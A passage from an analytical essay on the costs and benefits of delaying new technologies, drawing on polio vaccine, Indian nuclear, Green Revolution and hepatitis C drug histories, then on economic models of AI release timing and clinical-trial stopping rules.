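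Cutter had followed the guidelines. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, lists a combination of causes: a poorly understood process, insensitive tests, an extremely virulent strain of virus, and a seemingly trivial switch to glass filters. A jury found Cutter not negligent but still liable, because it had broken an implied promise that its product was safe. In Offit's view, this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry, until the government set up a separate system to compensate people harmed by vaccines.

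Officials extended their investigation to all the manufacturers and suspended the national vaccination programme. Other companies' vaccine began to return to use on May 13. The Public Health Service turned its minimum requirements into binding regulations, set up a better-staffed Division of Biologics Standards, and increased factory inspections. These changes were quick, but so many children missed their injections that the rush may have saved little time. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that 6.5 million of a planned 20 million children had received the vaccine.

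A few weeks' delay in April might not have prevented the deaths. Investigators strengthened the tests quickly partly because cases of paralysis in children had alerted them to a problem. Without those cases, officials might have spent the extra weeks checking the same incomplete records.

The government had not prepared for demand either. Roos writes on the History channel's website that the government owned no doses when it approved the vaccine, although a charity had bought nine million. Oveta Culp Hobby, the responsible cabinet secretary, told senators that "no one could have foreseen the public demand." This is hard to accept, given how much parents feared polio and how long the trial had lasted.

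### Atoms for Peace, 1953–1974

President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful purposes such as energy, farming and medicine. But a reactor running on uranium also produces plutonium, which a country can separate from the spent fuel and use in a bomb. A supplier therefore has to rely on inspections or the buyer's promises.

The Atoms for Peace programme supported a project in India that relied mainly on promises. According to the Nuclear Museum, Canada agreed in 1955 to provide a research reactor, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water the reactor needed to run. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in July 1960. According to the National Security Archive, the safeguards in Canada's agreement were minimal, and they left India wide scope to extract plutonium for explosives.

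India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", which it took to include some explosions. Engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours. US officials regarded India's plans as "tantamount" to developing weapons, because a device that could dig a harbour could also be used as a weapon. By 1968 the Canadian government had learned that India might be working on such a device, but the Canadian reactor in India had already been running for eight years.

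Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorized work on a nuclear device in September 1972, and India exploded it in the Rajasthan desert on May 18, 1974. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* reports that a team of about 75 scientists and engineers built it with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor.

Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports. This made later sales safer but could not reverse the earlier one. CIRUS ran until 2010, and India now has a sizable nuclear arsenal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Overview* explains that India remains outside the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, although it accepts inspections at particular facilities and has a waiver to trade in civilian nuclear technology.

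A Canadian refusal might not have stopped India. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a study published by the Wilson Center, notes that France and India negotiated an agreement on reactor technology in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech. India might have bought a reactor from France, or built one itself a few years later.

This is a good argument against expecting much from one supplier's refusal, but a weaker one against demanding better terms. Only a few countries could export reactors in the 1950s. If they had agreed then to require the inspections they later demanded, India would have had fewer alternatives. Even so, the exporters could have inspected only equipment and fuel, and could not have taken back what India's engineers had learned.

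### High-yield crops, from the 1960s

In the 1960s, plant breeders developed wheat and rice with short, strong stems that could carry much heavier heads of grain when farmers supplied enough fertilizer and water. Foundations and governments paid for much of the research, and governments in Asia promoted the seeds because they feared famine. The spread of these crops became known as the Green Revolution.

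Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimate how much would have been lost if improved crop varieties had arrived later. Breeders improved some crops earlier and more than others, for reasons unrelated to how any one country's economy was doing. Countries therefore benefited at different times and by different amounts, depending partly on what their farmers already grew. Comparing them helps separate the effect of the new seeds from other causes of growth.

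"Two Blades of Grass" finds that high-yielding crop varieties raised yields in the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010. It estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person there would have been 17% lower in 2010. The total loss would have been $83 trillion, or about a year of global output. Higher yields also slowed population growth, so the delay would have added 223 million people to the developing world.

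The ten-year figure deserves more confidence than a more dramatic estimate from the same research, that average income in the developing world might have been only half as high if the Green Revolution had never happened. Gollin and colleagues, quoted in Blattman's *The most important economic event of the past century*, warn that the income estimate is very uncertain and "depends on a somewhat implausible counterfactual." Even without the breeding programmes of the 1960s, somebody would probably have developed similar crops eventually.

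GDP leaves out some of the damage. In parts of north-western India, farmers irrigated the new crops with well water, often pumped with cheap or free electricity, and the water table fell for decades. A farmer who pumps groundwater faster than rain replaces it still adds to GDP until the well runs dry. The new crops also had environmental benefits. Marginal Revolution's *Give Thanks to the Green Revolution* (2021) notes that farming took up less land than it would have without them.

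The gains were also unequal. Farmers with irrigation and credit could use the new seeds at once, while those on dry land often could not, and grain prices fell for both groups. Much of Africa benefited late because its farmers relied on crops that breeders had improved more slowly. Averages such as the 17% loss do not show these differences, although the estimate depends on some countries having gained earlier and more than others.

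These side effects are a poor reason to have delayed the seeds. A ten-year wait would have postponed the damage to groundwater but would not have stopped governments from giving farmers cheap electricity for their pumps. Metering the wells from the start, or paying farmers in dry areas to grow crops that need less water, would probably have preserved more water with far less harm to people. Governments found it much harder to charge for pumping once millions of families depended on it being cheap.

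### Sofosbuvir, 2013–2019

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver, and as many as 5.2 million Americans had it in the early 2010s. In December 2013, US regulators approved sofosbuvir, which the drug company Gilead sold as Sovaldi. Older treatments had severe side effects and often failed, but newer drug combinations that include sofosbuvir cure more than 95% of patients with few side effects.

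Demand was easy to foresee. The Senate Finance Committee found that doctors had been "warehousing" patients, telling them to wait until they were very sick or a better drug arrived. Gilead priced a course of treatment at $84,000, or $1,000 a pill. The committee obtained company documents showing that Gilead had aimed to maximize revenue even though it had predicted that a lower price would let more patients get treatment.

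Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, covered about 700,000 people with hepatitis C. Treating all of them at the list price would have cost about $59 billion. State Medicaid programmes spent $1.3 billion on Sovaldi in 2014, before rebates, and treated less than 2.4% of these patients, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden-Grassley Sovaldi Investigation Finds Revenue-Driven Pricing Strategy Behind $84,000 Hepatitis Drug* (2015). At least 27 states restricted the drug to the sickest patients.

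Gilead defended the price by pointing to the cost per cure, and in a company filing quoted by BioSpace, it disagreed with many of the committee's conclusions. The price was arguably good value, because untreated hepatitis C can lead to a liver transplant. But the savings from a cure are spread over many years, while a state has to pay for the pills this year. Gilead offered states an extra discount of up to 10% if they dropped some or all of their restrictions. Accepting would have raised total spending for most states, because they would have treated many more people at only a slightly lower price per person. Five states reached agreements with Gilead for extra discounts in 2014.

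Competition did more to lower prices than the states' complaints. In December 2014, AbbVie won approval for a rival hepatitis C treatment, and three days later the country's largest manager of drug benefits made it the preferred option for the most common type of the virus. Gilead soon agreed to discounts with other large buyers, which industry sources put at around 40%. But most state programmes continued to ration these drugs for years.

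Louisiana tried a different kind of contract in July 2019. It agreed to pay Asegua Therapeutics, a Gilead subsidiary, a capped amount each year for five years, and could treat as many Medicaid patients and prisoners as it liked. Flynn, Lemont and Willage (2025) explain in *Subscriptions to Prescriptions* how this changed the state's incentives. Under the old system, the state paid a high price for each patient, so every new diagnosis strained the budget. The contract let it treat more patients without paying more, which gave it good reason to look for them.

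The contract suited Asegua too. Louisiana had been dividing about $30 million a year among six companies, and now Asegua would receive nearly all of it. Asegua would probably have had less reason to agree in 2014, when Gilead had little competition, because a seller with a monopoly can demand a fixed fee high enough to take most of the benefit. The contract came five and a half years after the cure, and a government that wanted the same deal as soon as the cure arrived would probably have paid far more.

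There is good evidence that expanding hepatitis C treatment helped. In *Spending to Save*, Callison, Conti and colleagues (2026) compared Medicaid patients who had hepatitis C with those who had diabetes or HIV. Hepatitis C treatment tripled, and new diagnoses fell by 23%. Spending an extra $37 million on the drugs saved $266 million over five years, or about $7 for each extra dollar spent.

The number of people Louisiana treated is less certain. Flynn and colleagues put it at 30,259 over the first four years, but the Louisiana Department of Health's *Over 11,000 Louisiana residents have accessed hepatitis C life-saving medication* (2022) gives just over 11,100 by June 2022. Flynn and colleagues used prescription data, and a 12-week course can take three monthly prescriptions, which may explain most of the gap. The state's figure is probably more accurate. It implies a cost of about $8,000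 per patient, if Louisiana paid $30 million a year, compared with roughly $27,000 in 2018.

Louisiana was behind its own target for treating hepatitis C. When the state signed its five-year contract, officials hoped to treat 31,000 people by the end of 2024, according to KPEL's *Louisiana Reaches Netflix Model Deal to Tackle Hepatitis C*. Three years into the contract, they had treated about a third of that number.

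A cheap supply alone was not enough to increase prescriptions. Washington state adopted a similar contract, but *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models and Implications for Access to Hepatitis C Medications* (Auty, 2021) found that prescriptions increased in Louisiana and not in Washington. Louisiana had also expanded testing and trained more doctors to treat the disease, which may explain the difference.

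### How far the comparison with AI holds

These five cases are useful for showing what can go wrong and how long it takes to fix, but they can't show how often useful technologies cause trouble. They are famous, and people tend to remember a launch that paralysed children better than one that went smoothly. Harmful delays are also easy to forget. Few people have heard of Zülzer's extract, because the patients it might have saved died of diabetes, as expected.

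| Case | Early sign of trouble | Main response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Failed production, spring 1922 | Lilly's purification process, December 1922 | 7 to 9 months |
| Polio vaccine | First report of a paralysed child, April 25, 1955 | Cutter's recall, April 27; other vaccine returns from May 13 | 2 days; 18 days |
| Atoms for Peace | Canada learns of India's possible device, 1968 | Suppliers agree on common export rules, after the 1974 test | More than 6 years |
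| High-yield crops | Falling water tables, over decades | Partial and local measures | Still incomplete |
| Sofosbuvir | Rationing, 2014 | Louisiana's contract, July 2019 | About 5 years |

People responded fastest to the harm that was easiest to recognize. Paralysis within three weeks of an injection, often in the same limb, left little doubt about the cause. The cause of a falling water table was less obvious, and farmers could blame a dry year. Many effects of AI on work and skills would probably be similarly hard to trace.

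Investigators in 1955 could also compare manufacturers, because several companies made the polio vaccine and most of the extra cases followed one company's product. AI offers fewer such comparisons. Every customer of a model can receive the same version on the same day, so a fault may affect everyone at once and leave no unaffected group. A staged release would make some comparison possible, provided the developer records who had access and when.

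AI can certainly spread faster. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine over roughly ten days. At the pace of ChatGPT's launch, about 17 million people would have received it in that time, or some 40 times as many. A warning system that takes two weeks, as the one in 1955 did, would leave far more people exposed. (The comparison is crude because most conversations with a chatbot are much less consequential than an injection.)

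Software is sometimes easier to recall than a physical product. Cutter had to trace its vials of polio vaccine and could not take back doses already injected, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer at once. Open weights, however, are harder to recall than the CIRUS reactor, which stayed in one known place. In this respect, they are closer to the knowledge that India's engineers had gained.

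The problem with discarded batches also applies to AI. A developer may train several versions of a model, reject some because they behave badly, and publish test results only for the version it releases. Like the vaccine records, those results could be accurate without showing how unreliable the process is. A regulator could also request test results for the rejected versions, which would take little time.

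High prices may be a shorter-lived problem for AI than for hepatitis C drugs. List prices for those drugs fell by up to 70% in about a decade, according to Flynn and colleagues, while the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by more than that in a single year. An institution that can't afford a model today might need to wait a year or two rather than six. Falling prices help less if its competitors can afford the newest model every year, or if a developer has too little computing power to serve everyone.

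Insulin and AI also differ in who controls the technology. Toronto could insist on quality and cheap supply partly because, as a university, it did not depend on insulin for its income. An AI developer has similar power over a model whose weights it keeps private, but it needs the revenue. In this it is more like Lilly, which tried to extend its exclusive rights and gave way when Toronto threatened its market. No independent owner like Toronto sets the terms on which today's leading developers supply their customers.

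Each of the older technologies also did a fairly specific job, so it was usually clear who should deal with its problems. The Public Health Service could halt a vaccine without affecting electricity or schools. A general-purpose AI model may help design drugs, write legal documents and run a company's computers at the same time. If officials withdrew it because of a fault in one use, they would interrupt all the others.

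## What does delay cost, and when is waiting worth it?

Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to improved crops would have been very costly. But a few days spent checking the records of rejected polio vaccine batches might have spared some children paralysis. Whether waiting is worth it depends on how much benefit is lost with each month of delay, how likely a serious hidden fault is, and whether anyone will use the time to look for it.

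### A two-month delay in numbers

Suppose a developer can release a useful AI system today or spend *T* months testing it first. The system would bring society benefits worth *B* a month, so waiting costs *T* × *B*. There is a chance *p* that it has a serious fault nobody has noticed, which would do harm *H* after a general release. If the fault exists, testing finds it with probability *s*, and the developer repairs it. On average, waiting prevents harm worth *p* × *s* × *H*, so it is worthwhile if

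*p* × *s* × *H* > *T* × *B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is $100 million a month, *T* is two months, *p* is 10%, *s* is 80% and *H* is $3,000 million. Releasing now has an expected cost of 0.1 × $3,000 million = $300 million. Waiting costs $200 million in lost benefits, plus 0.1 × 0.2 × $3,000 million = $60 million for faults that the tests miss, for a total of $260 million.

Waiting is slightly better than releasing now if the chance of a fault is 10%, but slightly worse if it is 8%, and no developer can estimate the chance of an unknown fault that precisely.

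A staged release is a third option. Suppose 10% of users get the system for two months and everyone else gets it afterwards. The other 90% lose two months of benefits, worth 180. Real use often exposes faults that tests miss, so suppose this stage finds 90% of them. The early users bear a tenth of the expected harm, or 30, whether or not the stage finds the fault. The remaining users bear their share only if the stage misses it, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 300 = 27. The total is 237, the lowest of the three options.

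This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. But one customer who steals the weights or builds a weapon might cause all the harm. Then the total loss from the staged release is 180 + 300 = 480, because finding the fault afterwards would not reduce the harm.

| Choice | Lost benefit | Total cost if harm grows with users | Total cost if any release causes the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
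| Release now | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Test for two months | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Release to 10% for two months | 180 | 237 | 480 |

Many faults will fall between these extremes. With these numbers, the staged release is worse than waiting if more than about 9% of the harm would follow from even the smallest release. A staged release also needs real use to reveal more faults than testing does. If the stage found only 80% of faults, as the tests do, it would cost 264. A developer planning a staged release should therefore ask what the worst single user could do, and what the first users will reveal that its own staff could not.

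The length of a delay also matters. Suppose the first month of testing would find 60% of faults and the second only another 20%. Testing for one month would then cost 100 + 120 = 220, less than testing for two. In this example, an extra month is worth it only if it raises the chance of finding the fault by more than 33 percentage points.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a developer can repair a fault at no cost once it finds one. If repairs took six months, society would lose another 600 in benefits whenever testing found a fault, which happens 8% of the time. That would raise the cost of waiting by 48 to 308, slightly more than the cost of releasing now, assuming *H* already includes the cost of withdrawing and repairing a released system.

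It also leaves out rivals. If a competitor releases an equally good system after one month, society loses about one month of benefits instead of two. But if the competitor's system has the same fault, much of the harm happens anyway, and the delay achieves little. The developer will also count customers who move to the rival, who are a loss to the company but not to society.

Discounting, which gives less weight to harms and benefits that come later, hardly matters over two months but can matter a great deal if the harm is far in the future. At 3% a year, a harm of 3,000 that arrives in thirty years counts as about 1,240 today. Testing would then save about 99 and lose 200. People who think future victims count as much as present ones will reject that calculation.

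Even a system with no hidden fault may be destabilizing in ways everyone can foresee, such as swamping clinics or putting junior lawyers out of work. Waiting can still help, but only if the affected institutions use the time to prepare. Suppose the disruption is certain to cause a loss of 1,000, a two-month delay causes a loss of 200, and two months' notice would let people prevent a quarter of the disruption. Waiting then prevents a loss of 250, for a net gain of 50. If nobody prepares, the delay only adds a loss of 200.

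### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting also has option value, which Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed for irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They asked whether to develop a natural area now, when development is permanent and people will learn more about its consequences later. Preserving the area now allows a better-informed choice later, so comparing the expected value of development with that of preservation isn't enough. Economists call this kind of option value *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that it works like a tax on developing immediately.

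The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest. Keeping the forest yields 320 in total if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later yields 140 either way. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest today would yield 200. Committing today to keep it forever is worth 190 on average, slightly less than clearing it now. Someone who waits to learn whether the forest is valuable can keep it if it is and clear it if it isn't, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average, more than either immediate commitment.

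Arrow and Fisher's argument allows for irreversible actions, because the lost option is one cost among others and may be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. Waiting also has no option value if it will never bring new knowledge.

The best objection to applying this theory to AI is that some knowledge may come only from using it. Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if people can learn only by acting, the case for some early action is stronger. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, whereas biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. AI involves both kinds of learning. A developer can privately test whether a model can design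 poisons, but may need to try it in real hospitals to learn how tired doctors use its advice. Even then, a few hospitals may be enough, just as an oil company doesn't need to drill the whole field.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients who die during the two months won't benefit from a better decision afterward. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* similarly points out that governments rarely repeal rules. A regulator who wants to keep options open should therefore prefer a delay that ends on a fixed date unless renewed.

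### Why a more powerful technology might need to spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that a better technology should sometimes spread more slowly. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

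As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. In one example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others later.

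Acemoglu and Lensman then compare two versions of the technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the version that improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years for the one that improves by 3.8%.

This is partly because faster improvement makes permanent damage grow faster. They discount the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026)). At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500 (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038)). The long-run benefits grow in the same way if no disaster happens, but most of them come so late that a short delay loses little of the total.

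The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a sensible timetable for AI, because they depend on a growth rate very close to the discount rate and on learning that takes decades. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors adopt the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, the main result reverses, and faster improvement should mean faster adoption.

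The more useful, qualitative result is that a large gain in capability calls for more caution where the damage would be large, permanent and greater for a more capable system. An AI model that runs a power grid might meet those conditions, while one that drafts holiday itineraries would not. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while temporarily barring adoption in those where the potential harm is greatest. They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

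Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That is a good reason not to delay systems whose harms a company could pay for. The argument is weaker when the harm would bankrupt the company or when no court could trace the harm to it.

Companies sometimes have their own reasons to hold back from using more capable AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes a firm that gives more capable AI broader access to its data and systems, so a break-in does more damage. If potential losses are high, the firm may use a better model less than it used a worse one. The effect weakens or disappears if the firm can limit what the model can access. Better access controls might therefore provide some of the benefits of a delay while still letting people use the system.

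### How much risk could faster growth justify?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a much more extreme trade-off, between economic growth and human extinction. In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works. Using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

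*v* ≤ *g* / *δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Here *g* / *δ* is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

The stopping point depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, *g* / *δ* would be only 5, and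 society should not start at all.

Medical benefits raise the level of risk worth accepting. In the second model, where the extinction risk comes all at once, Jones finds that with the quicker decline in the value of consumption, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth alone, but up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, whereas a longer life directly offsets the risk of death. This is a good reason to treat a jump that saves lives differently from one that mainly makes people richer.

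Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow pauses, and according to an August 2025 correction, pausing is optimal in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, since extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

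### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for safety over speed when future generations count, and for considerable speed when only people alive today do.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumes that people could eventually settle a large region of space, and that creating more happy lives is good in proportion to their number. On a conservative estimate, each second of delay then loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would lose all potential future lives, while even a delay of millions of years would lose only a small share of them, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom therefore concludes that cutting the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

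The conclusion is hard to apply to an ordinary release. At that rate, a two-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in six billion. Nobody can measure such a small change, or even tell whether the delay would lower the risk or raise it by helping a less careful rival. Many people also reject the premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist. It assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it would raise their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

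That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's basic formula for the best launch date then gives a delay of about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the delay is about nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because by then the deaths expected during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

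More elaborate versions discount the future and account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. In these, the best plan is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years, since researchers learn fastest when they can study the system itself. With safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire, for example by coming so early that people are less willing to pause again when it would help.

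Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future people and much of what living people care about. Few would accept a large chance of dying soon in return for a possible thousand years of life, and Bostrom's analysis does not require their consent. The objection about consent is particularly strong, because nobody could opt out of this risk the way a patient can refuse a risky operation. Bostrom acknowledges many of the paper's limits. In the preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors are missing.

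The case for accepting high risks also depends on an enormous benefit. If a system would add only one year to an average remaining life of 40 years, the same test would allow a 1 − 40/41, or about 2.4%, risk of killing everyone. That is still alarming, but far below 97%. An argument for rushing to superintelligence therefore gives much weaker support for rushing out a system that modestly improves medicine.

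### People who die waiting

People who want faster release often argue that regulators are too cautious because they get blamed for approving harmful products but not for delaying beneficial ones. If an approved product kills people, their families can demand an inquiry, but the victims of a delay are easy to overlook, like the diabetics whom Zülzer's extract might have saved. In the worked example, an official who gave lost benefits a quarter of their proper weight would delay the system even if the chance of a fault were just over 2%, although delay is worthwhile only above about 8%.

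Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, about five million a month. Only the deaths that a system would prevent count against delaying it, but there can still be many of them. A system that prevented one death in a thousand from the day of its release would save about 10,000 people in two months.

This is a strong argument for estimating lost lives before deciding on a delay, and for ending the delay early if the evidence is good enough, as researchers do when they stop a clinical trial because the treatment is clearly working. It is a weaker argument for leaving the decision to developers. In the worked example, a company that expected to pay for only half of the harm would compare a saving of 120 with a cost of 200, and release at once. (Companies also collect only part of the benefit, which pulls the other way.)

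Others reply that releasing an AI system sooner saves no lives if something else delays the benefit. Even Bostrom, who favours speed in many cases, doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients worldwide.

The reply is right about only some bottlenecks. Long trials don't reduce the loss from delay, because a drug designed two months later still reaches patients two months later. Full clinics, as in the drug-design example, do reduce the loss, but not to zero, because the best new candidates could have replaced weaker ones. If the lost benefit were 10 a month instead of 100, the total loss from testing for two months would be 20 + 60 = 80, compared with 300 from releasing at once. Patients would then gain more from extra trial capacity than from an earlier release.

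## How do medicines regulators release a treatment before they are sure of it?

For decades, medicines regulators and the researchers who run clinical trials have had to weigh the harm of delay against the chance of an undiscovered fault in the treatment. They have rules for ending a trial early because a treatment works, and several legal ways to give patients a drug while the evidence is incomplete. These measures have sometimes worked very well. But regulators have also authorized a drug that turned out not to work, and left others on the market for years without good evidence that they helped.

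### Stopping a trial because the treatment works

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a comparison, often a placebo. If the treatment works very well, patients in the comparison group may die without it before the trial reaches its planned end. But researchers who stop as soon as the results look good may be mistaking luck for a real effect, and their careers or a company's money may depend on the result.

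Many large trials therefore show their interim results only to an independent monitoring board, typically a few doctors and statisticians with no stake in the treatment. The board compares the groups on dates set in advance and recommends whether to continue. The doctors treating the patients don't see the comparison, and usually the company doesn't either.

Looking more than once raises the chance of a false positive. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a useless treatment effective. If they apply that standard at five evenly spaced looks, and stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 14%. (Five separate trials would give 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. The real figure is lower because each look includes the patients from earlier looks.)

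Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. They usually express the evidence as a *p*-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires a *p*-value of 0.001 or less at every interim look and leaves the final test at the usual 0.05. Four interim looks then add at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a false positive. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts much stricter and becomes less strict as data come in from more patients. At look *k* out of *K*, the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, must exceed *C* × √(*K*/*k*), where *C* is about 2.04 for five looks.

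| Look | Haybittle–Peto: largest *p*-value that stops the trial | O'Brien–Fleming: largest *p*-value that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | 0.05 | 0.041 |

### AZT, 1986

In 1986, when there was no treatment for AIDS, researchers were testing azidothymidine (AZT) against a placebo in 282 patients with AIDS or an advanced related illness. They planned to follow each patient for 24 weeks. By mid-September, according to Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids*, 16 of the 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. An independent board promptly recommended stopping the trial and giving AZT to the placebo patients.

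If AZT had done nothing, chance would have produced a split at least that lopsided about three times in 10,000, which is strong enough evidence to cross the Haybittle–Peto boundary. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports a final count of 19 deaths to one, but only 27 patients had completed the full 24 weeks.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, let some patients receive the AIDS drug AZT before approving it. About 4,500 patients were already receiving it under a special treatment plan when the approval came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs AIDS Drug That Can Prolong Patients’ Lives*. The Public Health Service's *Approval of AZT* (1987) records that the FDA reviewed the application in less than four months. The agency approved the drug in March 1987 only for the kinds of patients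 the data covered, and the manufacturer restricted distribution at first because supplies were short.

The trial was too short to show that the virus soon becomes resistant when AZT is used alone, after which most patients fall ill again. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (Geffen and Low, 2017) describes a later trial, Concorde, which tested whether infected people should take AZT before they had symptoms. Of the 877 people who started at once, 176 died or developed AIDS, compared with 171 of the 872 who waited. The early starters gained nothing and were more likely to carry resistant virus by the time they needed the drug. *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports that AZT was also toxic, particularly to bone marrow.

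Stopping the trial still looks right. More than one in nine placebo patients had died within months, and the board had enough evidence to decide whether the rest should get AZT. It did not have enough to determine whether healthier people should take the drug or how long the benefit would last. By 2015, a large trial using combinations of newer drugs had found that immediate treatment was best, and it too reported well ahead of schedule.

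### Why early results look too good

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because a result is more likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has inflated it. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early for benefit. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If full-length trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, a relative risk of 0.80, the relative risk in the stopped trials would typically be about 0.57 (0.80 × 0.71), a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled full-length trials showed no significant benefit.

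The exaggeration was about as large in trials that had a formal stopping rule. Such a rule limits how often researchers declare a useless drug effective, but it doesn't correct the size of the effect they report. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events, and trials stopped early often stop well below that number. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, an earlier review of 143 such trials, found that half had stopped after 66 events or fewer.

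Critics objected in a letter, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, that the comparison contained a logical error. At least part of the gap is probably an artefact, because trials that run to the end include those that had no early luck, so their average is likely to be somewhat too low. Some early results also hold up. In 1994 researchers stopped a trial of AZT in pregnant women after the drug cut transmission of HIV to their babies by two-thirds. *Prevention of mother–child transmission of HIV* describes that result as the start of 25 years of progress.

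Mueller, Montori and colleagues argue in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit* that stopping early raises serious ethical problems, because it can greatly overestimate the benefit when there have been few events. Patients outside the trial then choose a treatment based on inflated figures. A board can reasonably stop a trial to save the people in it, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on the drug should assume that the real effect is smaller than the trial reported.

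### Legal routes to an early release

For ordinary approval, the FDA requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) contrast this with the lower standard for an *emergency use authorization*, which requires only that it be reasonable to believe a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The government must declare an emergency before the FDA can issue one of these authorizations.

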